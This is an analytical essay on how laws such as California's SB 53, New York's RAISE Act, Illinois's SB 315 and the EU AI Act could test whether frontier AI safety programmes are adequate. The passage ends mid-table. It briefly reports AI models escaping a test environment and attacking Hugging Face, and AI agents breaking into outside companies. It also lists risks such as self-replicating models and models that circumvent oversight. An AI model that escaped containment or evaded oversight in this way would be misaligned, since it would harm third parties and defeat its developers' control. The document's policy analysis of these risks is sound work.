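# Adequacy standards for frontier AI safety programmes: how to write and apply a demanding test without a fixed formula

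## Background: safety programmes, rules and standards

A frontier AI safety programme consists of the policies, tests, safeguards, staff and decisions by which a developer of the most capable general-purpose AI models tries to find, reduce and monitor severe risks from those models. Statutes usually define such a company, called a frontier developer, by the computing power it uses in training and by its revenue or spending. The developer describes its programme in a document called a framework (a "frontier AI framework" in US state law). Some laws now require the developer to have a framework and follow it. An adequacy standard would add a legal test of whether the programme is good enough, and the difficulty is writing one that a developer cannot satisfy with paperwork alone.

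### What a programme contains

A programme starts from a short list of ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The most common risk categories are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automation of AI research at the level of a human expert. Some companies add others, such as a model that copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep running, or one that conceals goals that conflict with its developer's.

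Within a category, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set one at the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model at "High" could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at "Critical" could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

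Tests, usually called evaluations, show how close a model is to a threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds two kinds of protection. It limits what users can get out of the model, and it secures the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without those limits. The rest of a framework covers decisions, such as when to stop and who checks. METR divided the contents of frameworks into nine elements and counted how many frameworks had each one in December 2025.

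| Element | What it covers | Frameworks, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on dangerous use | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When the company will not release a model | 9 |
| Halting development | When the company will stop building it | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that draws out all the model can do | 7 |
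| Timing of evaluations | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How the company revises the framework | 12 |

This count shows only whether a company has text on each element. All twelve companies have text on accountability, but what METR counted there is a stated intention to set up oversight. Full elicitation is the rarest element, and the value of the test results depends on it, because a tester who never gives the model tools or extra training may badly underestimate what it can do.

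### From voluntary document to legal duty

METR introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy when it was called ARC Evals. ARC Evals defined this as a policy that states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling until those protections improve. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) presented such a policy as a signal of how likely a developer is to notice and react when further scaling has become too dangerous.

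Anthropic published the first one that same month, September 2023. It modelled its levels on the US biosafety levels for laboratories, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes are so detailed that they cover where to put the sinks for handwashing. But Anthropic was setting requirements for a changing subject, and it expected its own version to be less stable than the laboratory system. It wrote that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly be necessary.

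Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in late 2023, the UK government asked developers to outline their safety policies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more have joined since. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice the same month. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their systems and others independently check their safety claims. It also noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills on published safety protocols with annual third-party audits. SB 53, passed in 2025 and in force from 2026, made safety policies a legal requirement in California.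 The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers many of the same topics.

Lawmakers thus adopted a type of document that companies had developed for themselves, and did so before anyone had settled how to judge its quality.

### Rules and standards

"Drive no faster than 70 miles an hour" is a rule. Its content is fixed before anyone gets into a car, and a driver can check compliance on the speedometer. "Drive safely" is a standard: a legal command whose content a court or an official settles afterwards, on the facts. The two can come apart. Someone doing 65 in thick fog keeps to the limit and is not driving safely, while someone doing 75 at dawn on a dry, empty motorway breaks the limit and may endanger nobody. (Engineers also use "standard" for a technical specification of the kind that the International Organization for Standardization publishes. Such a document can be full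 of rules.)

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis by a Harvard law professor, is the usual starting point for choosing between rules and standards. It compares the costs of making, obeying and enforcing each. A rule typically costs more to make, because someone has to work out the right content in advance. A standard tends to cost more to obey, because each person has to work out what it will require, and more to enforce, because the adjudicator has to work out what it required of past conduct.

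A simplified calculation, which is not Kaplow's own, shows how these costs trade off. Suppose a rule costs 100 units to make and 1 unit each time someone obeys it or a court applies it, while a standard costs 10 to make and 4 each time. After *n* uses the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 10 + 4*n*, so the rule is cheaper after more than 30 uses. In general, the rule is cheaper once *n* exceeds the extra cost of making it divided by the saving per use. A speed limit passes that point almost at once because there are millions of drivers. Frontier developers are few and each releases a limited number of models, so a rule for them would be used much less often. If the risks also change so quickly that the legislature has to rework the rule every year or two, most of the 100 units must be spent again each time. On cost alone, a standard therefore seems the better choice for frontier AI.

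Kaplow also gives an argument for rules. When people can easily find out what a rule means for something they are about to do, they are more likely to comply with the law than under a standard whose content is settled only after they act. A developer under a standard has to guess what a court will later call adequate, and it has a strong financial incentive to guess in its own favour.

Kaplow also distinguished how detailed a law is from when its content is decided, and he returned to this distinction in an encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can be very crude, such as "no release without a test", while a court applying the standard of "reasonable care" may examine a single company in great detail. Someone drafting an adequacy standard can therefore ask for a detailed assessment without writing the details into the statute.

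The companies' own frameworks already mix rules and standards. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which work like rules. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds, citing flexibility. OpenAI will not deploy a model at its High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, which is a standard, though one OpenAI applies to itself.

### The case for starting with principles

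Schuett and his co-authors appear to have been the first to work through this choice for frontier AI one requirement at a time. They use "principle" for roughly what Kaplow calls a standard, and they put principles and rules at opposite ends of a spectrum. They object to early rules partly because nobody can draft a good one without knowing what adequate behaviour looks like, and partly because rules about a new technology become outdated quickly. Rules also encourage box-ticking and gaming. Their example is Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests.

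On this account, principles have their own drawbacks. They give companies less certainty, and they cost more to enforce because the regulator has to decide case by case. They also shift part of the responsibility for meeting the law's purpose onto the company, which can leave gaps in accountability. Kaplow says a standard gets its content when someone adjudicates, whereas Schuett and colleagues say the company fills in the content when it interprets the principle and acts on it. Both are right about different stages, and in practice the developer's interpretation is the only one in operation until someone adjudicates.

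To decide how specific a requirement should be, they ask how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the companies' incentives match the public interest. They then apply these questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government list, and the answers differ a good deal:

- Duties to report information to government can already be quite specific. It is fairly clear what to ask for, and companies have reasons to hold back.
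- Security requirements belong somewhere in the middle, since national security experts have relevant knowledge to lend even though attacks on AI systems are a young field.
- Requirements for evaluations should stay abstract, because testing was still "more art than science" and the best way to draw out a model's abilities varies from model to model.
- A duty to have a scaling policy should stay abstract too, with the law describing little more than the policy's purpose and main components.

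The last of these is roughly the form that the Californian duty later took. Schuett and colleagues, however, proposed combining it with oversight by regulators and independent third parties. The regulators would have access to company information and the power to correct bad practice, and might keep staff permanently in the developers' offices. Without that oversight, each company decides for itself what a principle requires.

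Schuett and colleagues expect the law to become more rule-based as good practice becomes established. US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with specific requirements and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the early rules had proved burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. They explain the difference by who knew more at the outset. The first nuclear regulators knew more than industry because the US military had developed the technology, whereas in AI, industry knows more than regulators.

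The recommendation rests on seven stated assumptions, and the chapter accepts that a reader who rejects some of them might reasonably want more rules. It depends most on the assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. This seems plausible, because a competent reader can find the flaw in a safety argument without being able to draft the rule that would have prevented it. But regulators need expertise to do this, and another assumption is that their expertise and access to information are limited, which is why the chapter calls for building up capacity urgently. A third assumption is that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. The chapter concedes that this could favour rules, because companies will interpret a principle to suit themselves, or principles, because companies will game a rule.

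### Three questions about one programme

Suppose a developer publishes a framework on its website that promises to ask every new model 100 multiple-choice questions about pathogens, and to add a filter on biology answers if the model gets more than 90 right. The company tests its next model, records a score of 84 and releases the model without the filter.

In this example, the developer has a safety programme and follows its own framework to the letter, which answers the compliance question. Neither fact shows whether the framework would reduce the risk enough, which is the adequacy question. The quiz may be a poor measure of whether the model could talk a novice through laboratory work, perhaps nobody tested the model with a search tool, and the figure of 90 may have no basis. An inspector could check every log at the company without examining any of these possible flaws.

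A developer can comply with its framework without having an adequate safety programme. If the framework had set the threshold at 80, the same model with the same score would have needed the filter, yet the developer could have complied fully with either version. A second company with a far stricter framework would be non-compliant if it ran one of its many tests a week late, but its programme would quite possibly be safer. In 2023, ARC Evals was already asking both how a developer would ensure that it carried out its commitments as intended and what room there would be for critique by third parties. Third parties can also criticise the commitments themselves.

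A legislature has two obvious ways to require an adequate safety programme. It can list what the programme must do, such as cover biological risk, set a threshold and test before release. The quiz satisfies every item on that list. Or it can require the developer to reduce risk to an acceptable level. The developer then writes that it has considered its test results and judges the remaining risk acceptable, and anyone who disagrees first has to establish what "acceptable" meant. Making either rule stricter doesn't help much. A longer list has more items that a developer can satisfy trivially and more that will go out of date. Replacing "acceptable" with a sterner word such as "robust" changes little until someone other than the developer decides what the word required.

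## What frontier AI laws now require of a safety programme

California, New York and Illinois each require the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union regulates many of the same companies through Article 55 of its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice. The three state laws mostly list topics that the framework must cover. The EU regime is closer to a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, with detailed procedures for deciding what is acceptable. Congress has passed no comparable law, though *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, notes several bipartisan proposals. It also notes a narrower Connecticut statute on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

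An invented company, Developer X, helps to compare the four regimes. It earns more than $500 million a year and trains models large enough for all of them to cover it. Its twelve-page framework gives every topic on the state lists a paragraph. In it, X promises "appropriate" testing before each release, sets no measurable threshold for adding safeguards, and reserves the right to revise the document at any time. As far as anyone can tell, X follows the framework.

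### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies in full to "large frontier developers". According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

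The framework duty is in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
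3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. internal governance to make sure that all this happens
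10. managing risk from its own internal use of its models, including a model that circumvents oversight

A developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, because the section requires it to "implement" and "comply with" that framework. On adequacy, the developer must publish a framework that "describes how" it "approaches" each topic, but the section sets no level of safety that the approach must reach. The fourth topic mentions "adequacy", but it requires the developer only to describe how it approaches its own review of adequacy. A developer that truthfully describes a cursory review has arguably done all that the fourth topic requires.

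The California Legislature (2025) had a higher standard in mind. It wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that the act was meant to create transparency, but that collective safety would also depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Due care is a term from negligence law, and a duty to take it would be an adequacy standard. But findings explain a law's purpose and impose no duty, and the framework section does not repeat the phrase.

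Developer X's paragraph on each topic therefore probably passes, since the section fixes no length and no degree of detail.

It is less clear whether the law allows X's framework to lack a measurable threshold. The second topic could be read as presupposing that a developer uses thresholds, in which case a framework without any has left the topic out. It could also be read as requiring X only to describe its approach, and "our senior staff judge each model individually" is an approach. The bill's history slightly favours X. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, apparently of an earlier draft, describes amendments that would have made developers include capability thresholds in their protocols and disclose when a model exceeded them. A seemingly later analysis by the same committee says the bill recast those protocols as frameworks and simplified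 the disclosure requirements. The final text has no separate duty to announce that a model has crossed a threshold. Industry practice also gives X some support, since three of the twelve frameworks in METR's count of December 2025 had no capability thresholds. Even on the stricter reading, nothing in the section requires a threshold to be measurable, so X could probably fix the omission by adding one vague sentence about "significant" capabilities.

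X can keep its freedom to revise the framework and still comply, with few added duties. The sixth topic covers "any criteria that trigger updates", so a company with no such criteria has none to describe. X must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but the justification does not have to convince anyone. The section also does not clearly require X to publish the change before acting on it. On a literal reading, X could drop a promised test on the first of the month, release a model on the second and publish its reasons on the thirtieth. A court might hold X to the old version until the new one is published, but the text does not settle the point.

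SB 53's ban on false statements limits what a developer can call "appropriate". A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it implements and complies with its framework. The law exempts a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone does not protect a company. If a developer calls its testing appropriate while its own engineers are writing memos about how poor the tests are, the Attorney General has grounds to sue.

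This exception is the closest SB 53 comes to the adequacy question. A court has to look at X's tests to decide whether X could reasonably call them appropriate. But the question arises only because X used the word "appropriate". If X had promised only "testing" in its framework, with no claim about its quality, the court would have much less to examine.

The law also requires a transparency report, which may be more informative than the framework. A large developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. X could not rely on the word "appropriate" here, because it would have to summarise what it did and what it found. It could still report that no outside evaluators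 took part. It could also redact what it must to protect trade secrets or security, provided it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the original for five years.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York came close to having an adequacy standard. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Hochul negotiated an amendment before she would accept the law. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the original in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the whole article with a text close to California's. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

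The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same ten topics, 30-day rule on changes and ban on false statements as California's law, with the same exception to the ban. The framework duty differs by a few words. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" it.

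"Handles" suggests current practice, whereas an approach can be little more than an attitude. "In detail" is the more useful change for an enforcer, because the act allows a penalty against a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". If X's framework had only one paragraph on the security of model weights, for example, the Attorney General could argue that it is not detailed and therefore not compliant. The act's findings would support that argument, because they record that some developers' existing disclosures were not "consistent and sufficient". They also call for standardised and objective disclosures, and a promise of "appropriate" testing is hardly objective.

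X would answer that the act never defines "in detail", but a rule may yet define it. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to adopt rules that implement the article. A rule on how much detail each topic needs seems to fall squarely within that power, and it could require X to name its tests and say when it runs them. A rule that set a maximum level of risk would be much easier to challenge, because the only requirements the act mentions beyond those it sets out are additional reporting and publication.

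Even read generously, the words "in detail" do not require a company's safety programme to be adequate. The company with the pathogen quiz could describe it over forty pages, including every question and the scoring method. That would be some improvement, since outside experts could see that the test was poor, but New York's act would not make the company replace it.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois went back to California's wording. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version the bill's first chamber passed, a large developer must publish a framework that "describes how" it "approaches" the ten topics. Governor Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The wording of the signed act may differ from the engrossed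 text quoted here.

Illinois's frontier AI safety act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). On that date, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, and the whistleblower provisions begin. The duty to have a framework does not start until 1 January 2028, along with a yearly independent audit of whether the developer complies with the act's framework section.

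Developer X gets much the same result in Illinois as in California. The auditor will check X against a section that requires descriptions, and can report substantial compliance after finding that all ten paragraphs are in place and that X does what they describe.

Two other provisions differ from California's. The summaries in a large developer's transparency report must be machine-readable, which should help outsiders compare companies. Illinois also has a safe harbour that lets a developer comply instead with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets certain conditions, including equivalent treatment of catastrophic risk and equivalent audits. New York has a similar provision, but only for incident reports. A future federal law could therefore replace the Illinois framework duty for any developer that chose it. Whether that made the requirements stricter or weaker would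 depend on how strictly the state agency interpreted "substantially equivalent".

Companies are already treating the three laws as one. Mondaq reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and, on the day it passed the Illinois House, released a governance framework designed to align with all three states' laws. If a company writes one document for all three states, the strictest wording should in practice govern all of it, so New York's two extra words matter more than they seem to.

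### The EU route

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk in SB 53 because it includes serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

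The article requires companies to do things, where the state laws require them to describe what they do. A provider (the act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) must:

- evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them
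- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure

These duties raise the adequacy question directly, since a provider whose tests are behind the state of the art has broken the law however well it describes them. But Article 55 contains little guidance on what is adequate. It uses the word "adequate" only for cybersecurity, sets no threshold for sufficient mitigation, and doesn't mention a framework.

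The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027.

Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs may rely on the code to show that it complies with Article 55 until the EU adopts a formal technical standard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

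1. **Framework.** The company writes a "state-of-the-art" framework and gives the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, an unredacted copy. The code defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A company therefore cannot defend its framework merely by pointing out that its competitors do the same.
2. **Risk identification.** The company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. It also has to look for others.
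3. **Risk tiers.** For each of the four, it defines tiers in terms of what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The framework describes the safeguards that each tier would call for.
4. **Acceptance decision.** The company assesses the model, compares the results with its tiers and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess again, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.
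5. **Model report.** The company sends the AI Office a report that justifies this decision in detail. The report has to include the conditions under which the justification would stop holding, such as a new technique that draws more ability out of the model.
6. **Framework assessment.** At least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reason to think that something has undermined the framework, the company assesses it on two counts. One is adherence, meaning whether the company has followed the framework. The other is adequacy, meaning whether the measures in it are appropriate for the risks, both now and over the next twelve months.

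The sixth step requires the company to answer the compliance question and the adequacy question separately, which none of the three state laws does. The weakness is that the company itself picks the tiers and the margin, and then decides what is acceptable. The code sets no figure for an acceptable chance of catastrophe, and could hardly have done so while nobody can measure that chance reliably. The company from the quiz example could offer "more than 90 correct answers" as a measurable tier. The duty to justify should prevent this, because the company would have to explain to the AI Office why a model that scores 84 is safe.

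That duty matters only because the AI Office can reject a bad explanation. Under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act. The Commission may demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The provider therefore decides on adequacy first, and the Commission can overrule that decision.

A company that has not signed the code of practice, such as Meta, has the same duties under Article 55. The act requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. "Adequate" is again undefined, but the company has the burden of showing that its means are good enough. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. In practice,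 the Commission is likely to assess even companies that rejected the code against it.

The Commission could not fine providers for breaching these duties until 2 August 2026. By late November 2026 it had held that power for less than four months, far too short a time for a contested case to pass through the EU courts and produce a ruling on what "state of the art" requires. To judge whether its framework is good enough, a provider has to rely on the code, the guidelines and its own dealings with the AI Office.

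Developer X would fail as a signatory because it has no measurable tiers, and the code allows no substitute for them for the four specified risks. Without tiers, X can't make the acceptance decision in the way the code prescribes, so it would have no criteria to apply in its model report. If X had not signed, it would not breach the code, but it would have to persuade the Commission that a twelve-page document with no thresholds was part of an adequate alternative. The outcome would depend on what else X could produce, because Article 55 applies to what a company does, and X might have excellent tests that are not in its framework.

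| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU code, if X signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty binds from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025 (Article 55) |
| One paragraph per topic | Probably passes | Doubtful: "in detail" | Probably passes | Fails: criteria need justification |
| "Appropriate" testing | Passes if honest and reasonable | Doubtful | Passes if honest and reasonable | Fails unless the tests are state of the art |
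| No measurable threshold | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fails |
| Revision at will | Passes, with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Fails if a revision leaves it below the state of the art |

### The case for disclosure first

The state legislatures could have written more demanding laws, and New York's briefly did. The best argument for holding back comes from the people who designed the approach. Bommasani and colleagues recommended "trust but verify" to California in 2025, and a year into SB 53, several of the people behind that report wrote *Trust but Verify* for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In it, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma. A legislature that acts early may lock in ineffective rules, and one that waits may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most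 of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and makes them disclose it, while public bodies check their claims. Later laws can then draw on what everyone has learned.

Singer and colleagues do not treat disclosure as enough to make AI safe. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise presents transparency as a way to provide the information that later policy will need. This approach has spread quickly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three enacted laws.

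The argument is strong. Schuett and colleagues' objection to early rules supports it, and a disclosure requirement is easy to reverse. Disclosure also has some benefits that don't depend on a regulator, because rivals, journalists and academics can read a framework and point out what is missing.

But the argument depends on how much detail the frameworks contain. Singer and colleagues list "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the choices California must make at the start of implementation, alongside which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports, and they expect these choices to shape the state's management of AI risk for years. Suppose a company writes that it will run a named test and add a named safeguard if a model scores above 60. If a model that scores 45 then helps someone do serious damage, legislators learn that the threshold was too high or that the test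 missed what the model could do. If Developer X's model does the same damage, they learn almost nothing from its framework, because no incident can prove a word like "appropriate" wrong. If a law is meant to generate evidence, that is a reason to reject X's framework, regardless of whether X is safe.

The disclosure-first view therefore seems to imply that a framework should at least be specific enough that it could be shown to be wrong. A state could require that without deciding how much risk is acceptable. New York's "in detail" wording may already be a sufficient basis for this requirement if the new office makes a rule to that effect. California's "describes how" wording is a weaker basis.

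One of the Carnegie report's thirteen writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. A member of the report's advisory group is now at OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field, and readers can judge the report's reasoning without considering them. Still, AI companies might well like an approach that trusts them to design their own safeguards.

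### The objection that disclosure sets no minimum

A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a clear, detailed and honest account of a programme that is much too weak. Disclosure improves a programme only if someone reacts to it. Customers may not care about a risk that would fall mainly on other people, and investors may prefer an earlier release. The state can object to a missing document or a false statement, but SB 53 gives it no ground to object to poor safeguards that are honestly described.

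Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness, as it had been in force for little more than a month (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). By November, AI agents had broken into outside companies, which changed the evidence dilemma. Singer and colleagues themselves describe once-hypothetical risks as serious and documented. This weakens the case for waiting, but it doesn't show that anyone yet knows which minimum would have prevented the incidents.

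Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, has now endorsed minimum standards for AI companies. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations from a four-person expert panel, the first of which is that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards for every AI company to follow, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations are not law, but legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

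Two days before Newsom's announcement, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that OpenAI failed "to adequately secure and monitor" its testing, which he argues was a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive, and he wants a judge to order it to change its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

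The nuisance claim brings the adequacy question before a court under general law, which long predates frontier AI. This partly answers the objection, because a company with a weak programme may still be liable even if its framework satisfies SB 53. New York's act states expressly that its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing remedies. But the suit came four months after the Hugging Face attack, too late to prevent it. With no statutory definition to start from, the court will also have to work out what security would have been adequate for such tests, and a developer planning its next test has to guess the answer.

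## How a safety duty is met on paper without reducing risk

Developer X and the company with the pathogen quiz are invented, but real companies have published text with the same faults. Formulaic compliance, or box-ticking, means meeting the wording of a duty with measures that do little for its purpose. A company can do this honestly and without breaking its own rules. It can even happen by accident, because the people who write a framework often don't know which safeguards will work.

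### Seven routes

Most of the examples below come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which graded the published frameworks of twelve companies.

The crudest way to meet a safety duty on paper is to restate the statute. A law requires the developer to describe how it secures its model weights, and the developer writes that it secures them appropriately. xAI came close to this when it wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and gave no detail. A reviewer can spot such a paragraph by checking whether a competitor could paste it into its own framework unchanged.

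A company can also promise to assess, review and escalate without committing to any particular action, whatever the assessment finds. Google DeepMind, for instance, describes "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The test is whether any finding would oblige the company to do something it would rather not do.

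Some thresholds are so vague that no model could be shown to cross them. Several companies say they will act if a model gives attackers "meaningful uplift" (extra ability to cause harm), but don't specify how much is meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is more precise: a full model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. People could still disagree about whether that had happened, but the disagreement would be about evidence. Precision isn't enough by itself. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five frameworks with international risk-management standards and found that companies often don't explain why they chose a threshold or how a test result relates to the likelihood and severity of harm.

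Tests can be too weak to find anything. In five of the twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found no sign that testers would try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would. Seven had little or nothing on how later fine-tuning or added tools might make a model more capable. A useful check is whether the test would have caught a model that everyone already agrees is dangerous. If nobody has tried that, a clean result could mean a safe model or a useless test. (The authors of the safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft made a related mistake, in that they assumed the aircraft was safe before they looked.)

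Narrow scope is harder to notice because the problem is what the document omits. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because it considers the research on them immature. Unlike most companies, it gives a reason, but that reason excludes risks precisely because nobody has measured them well. None of the twelve companies described a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed.

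A company's safety commitments can also be narrower in one document than in another. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. It applies "relevant parts" of the approach in OpenAI's broader Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI describes some of its internal practices as going beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also handles regulatory requirements in separate documents. This is reasonable because each law has its own definitions. But SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under that law, and this duty probably doesn't cover a promise that appears only in the broader document, although the ban on misleading statements may still apply to it. A reviewer therefore needs to compare both documents.

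The exceptions a company grants itself are usually visible in its wording. It says it "may" consider a pause instead of that it "will" pause, or that it will act "as appropriate" instead of by a set date. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which gives it four or five separate ways to avoid a shutdown. OpenAI's safety advisory group reviews the evidence on each model, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can decide without the group. Most businesses need someone with that power, but a legal test should focus on whether anyone outside the company learns that the leadership used it, and why.

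The last way to meet a duty on paper is to rewrite a commitment before it becomes binding. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds. Each document looks unremarkable alone, so a reviewer can find the problem only by comparing the versions and checking their dates against model release dates.

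### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed what the frameworks commit each of the twelve companies to do. They took their 65 criteria from a model framework that adapts practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them against a tolerance, treating them with safeguards, and governance. For each of the 780 scores, one per company for each criterion, they published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

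Each score is one of seven values from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the practice, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary treatment. A firm "we will" earns more than "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did it for governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

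| | Median | Highest company | Best of every company combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
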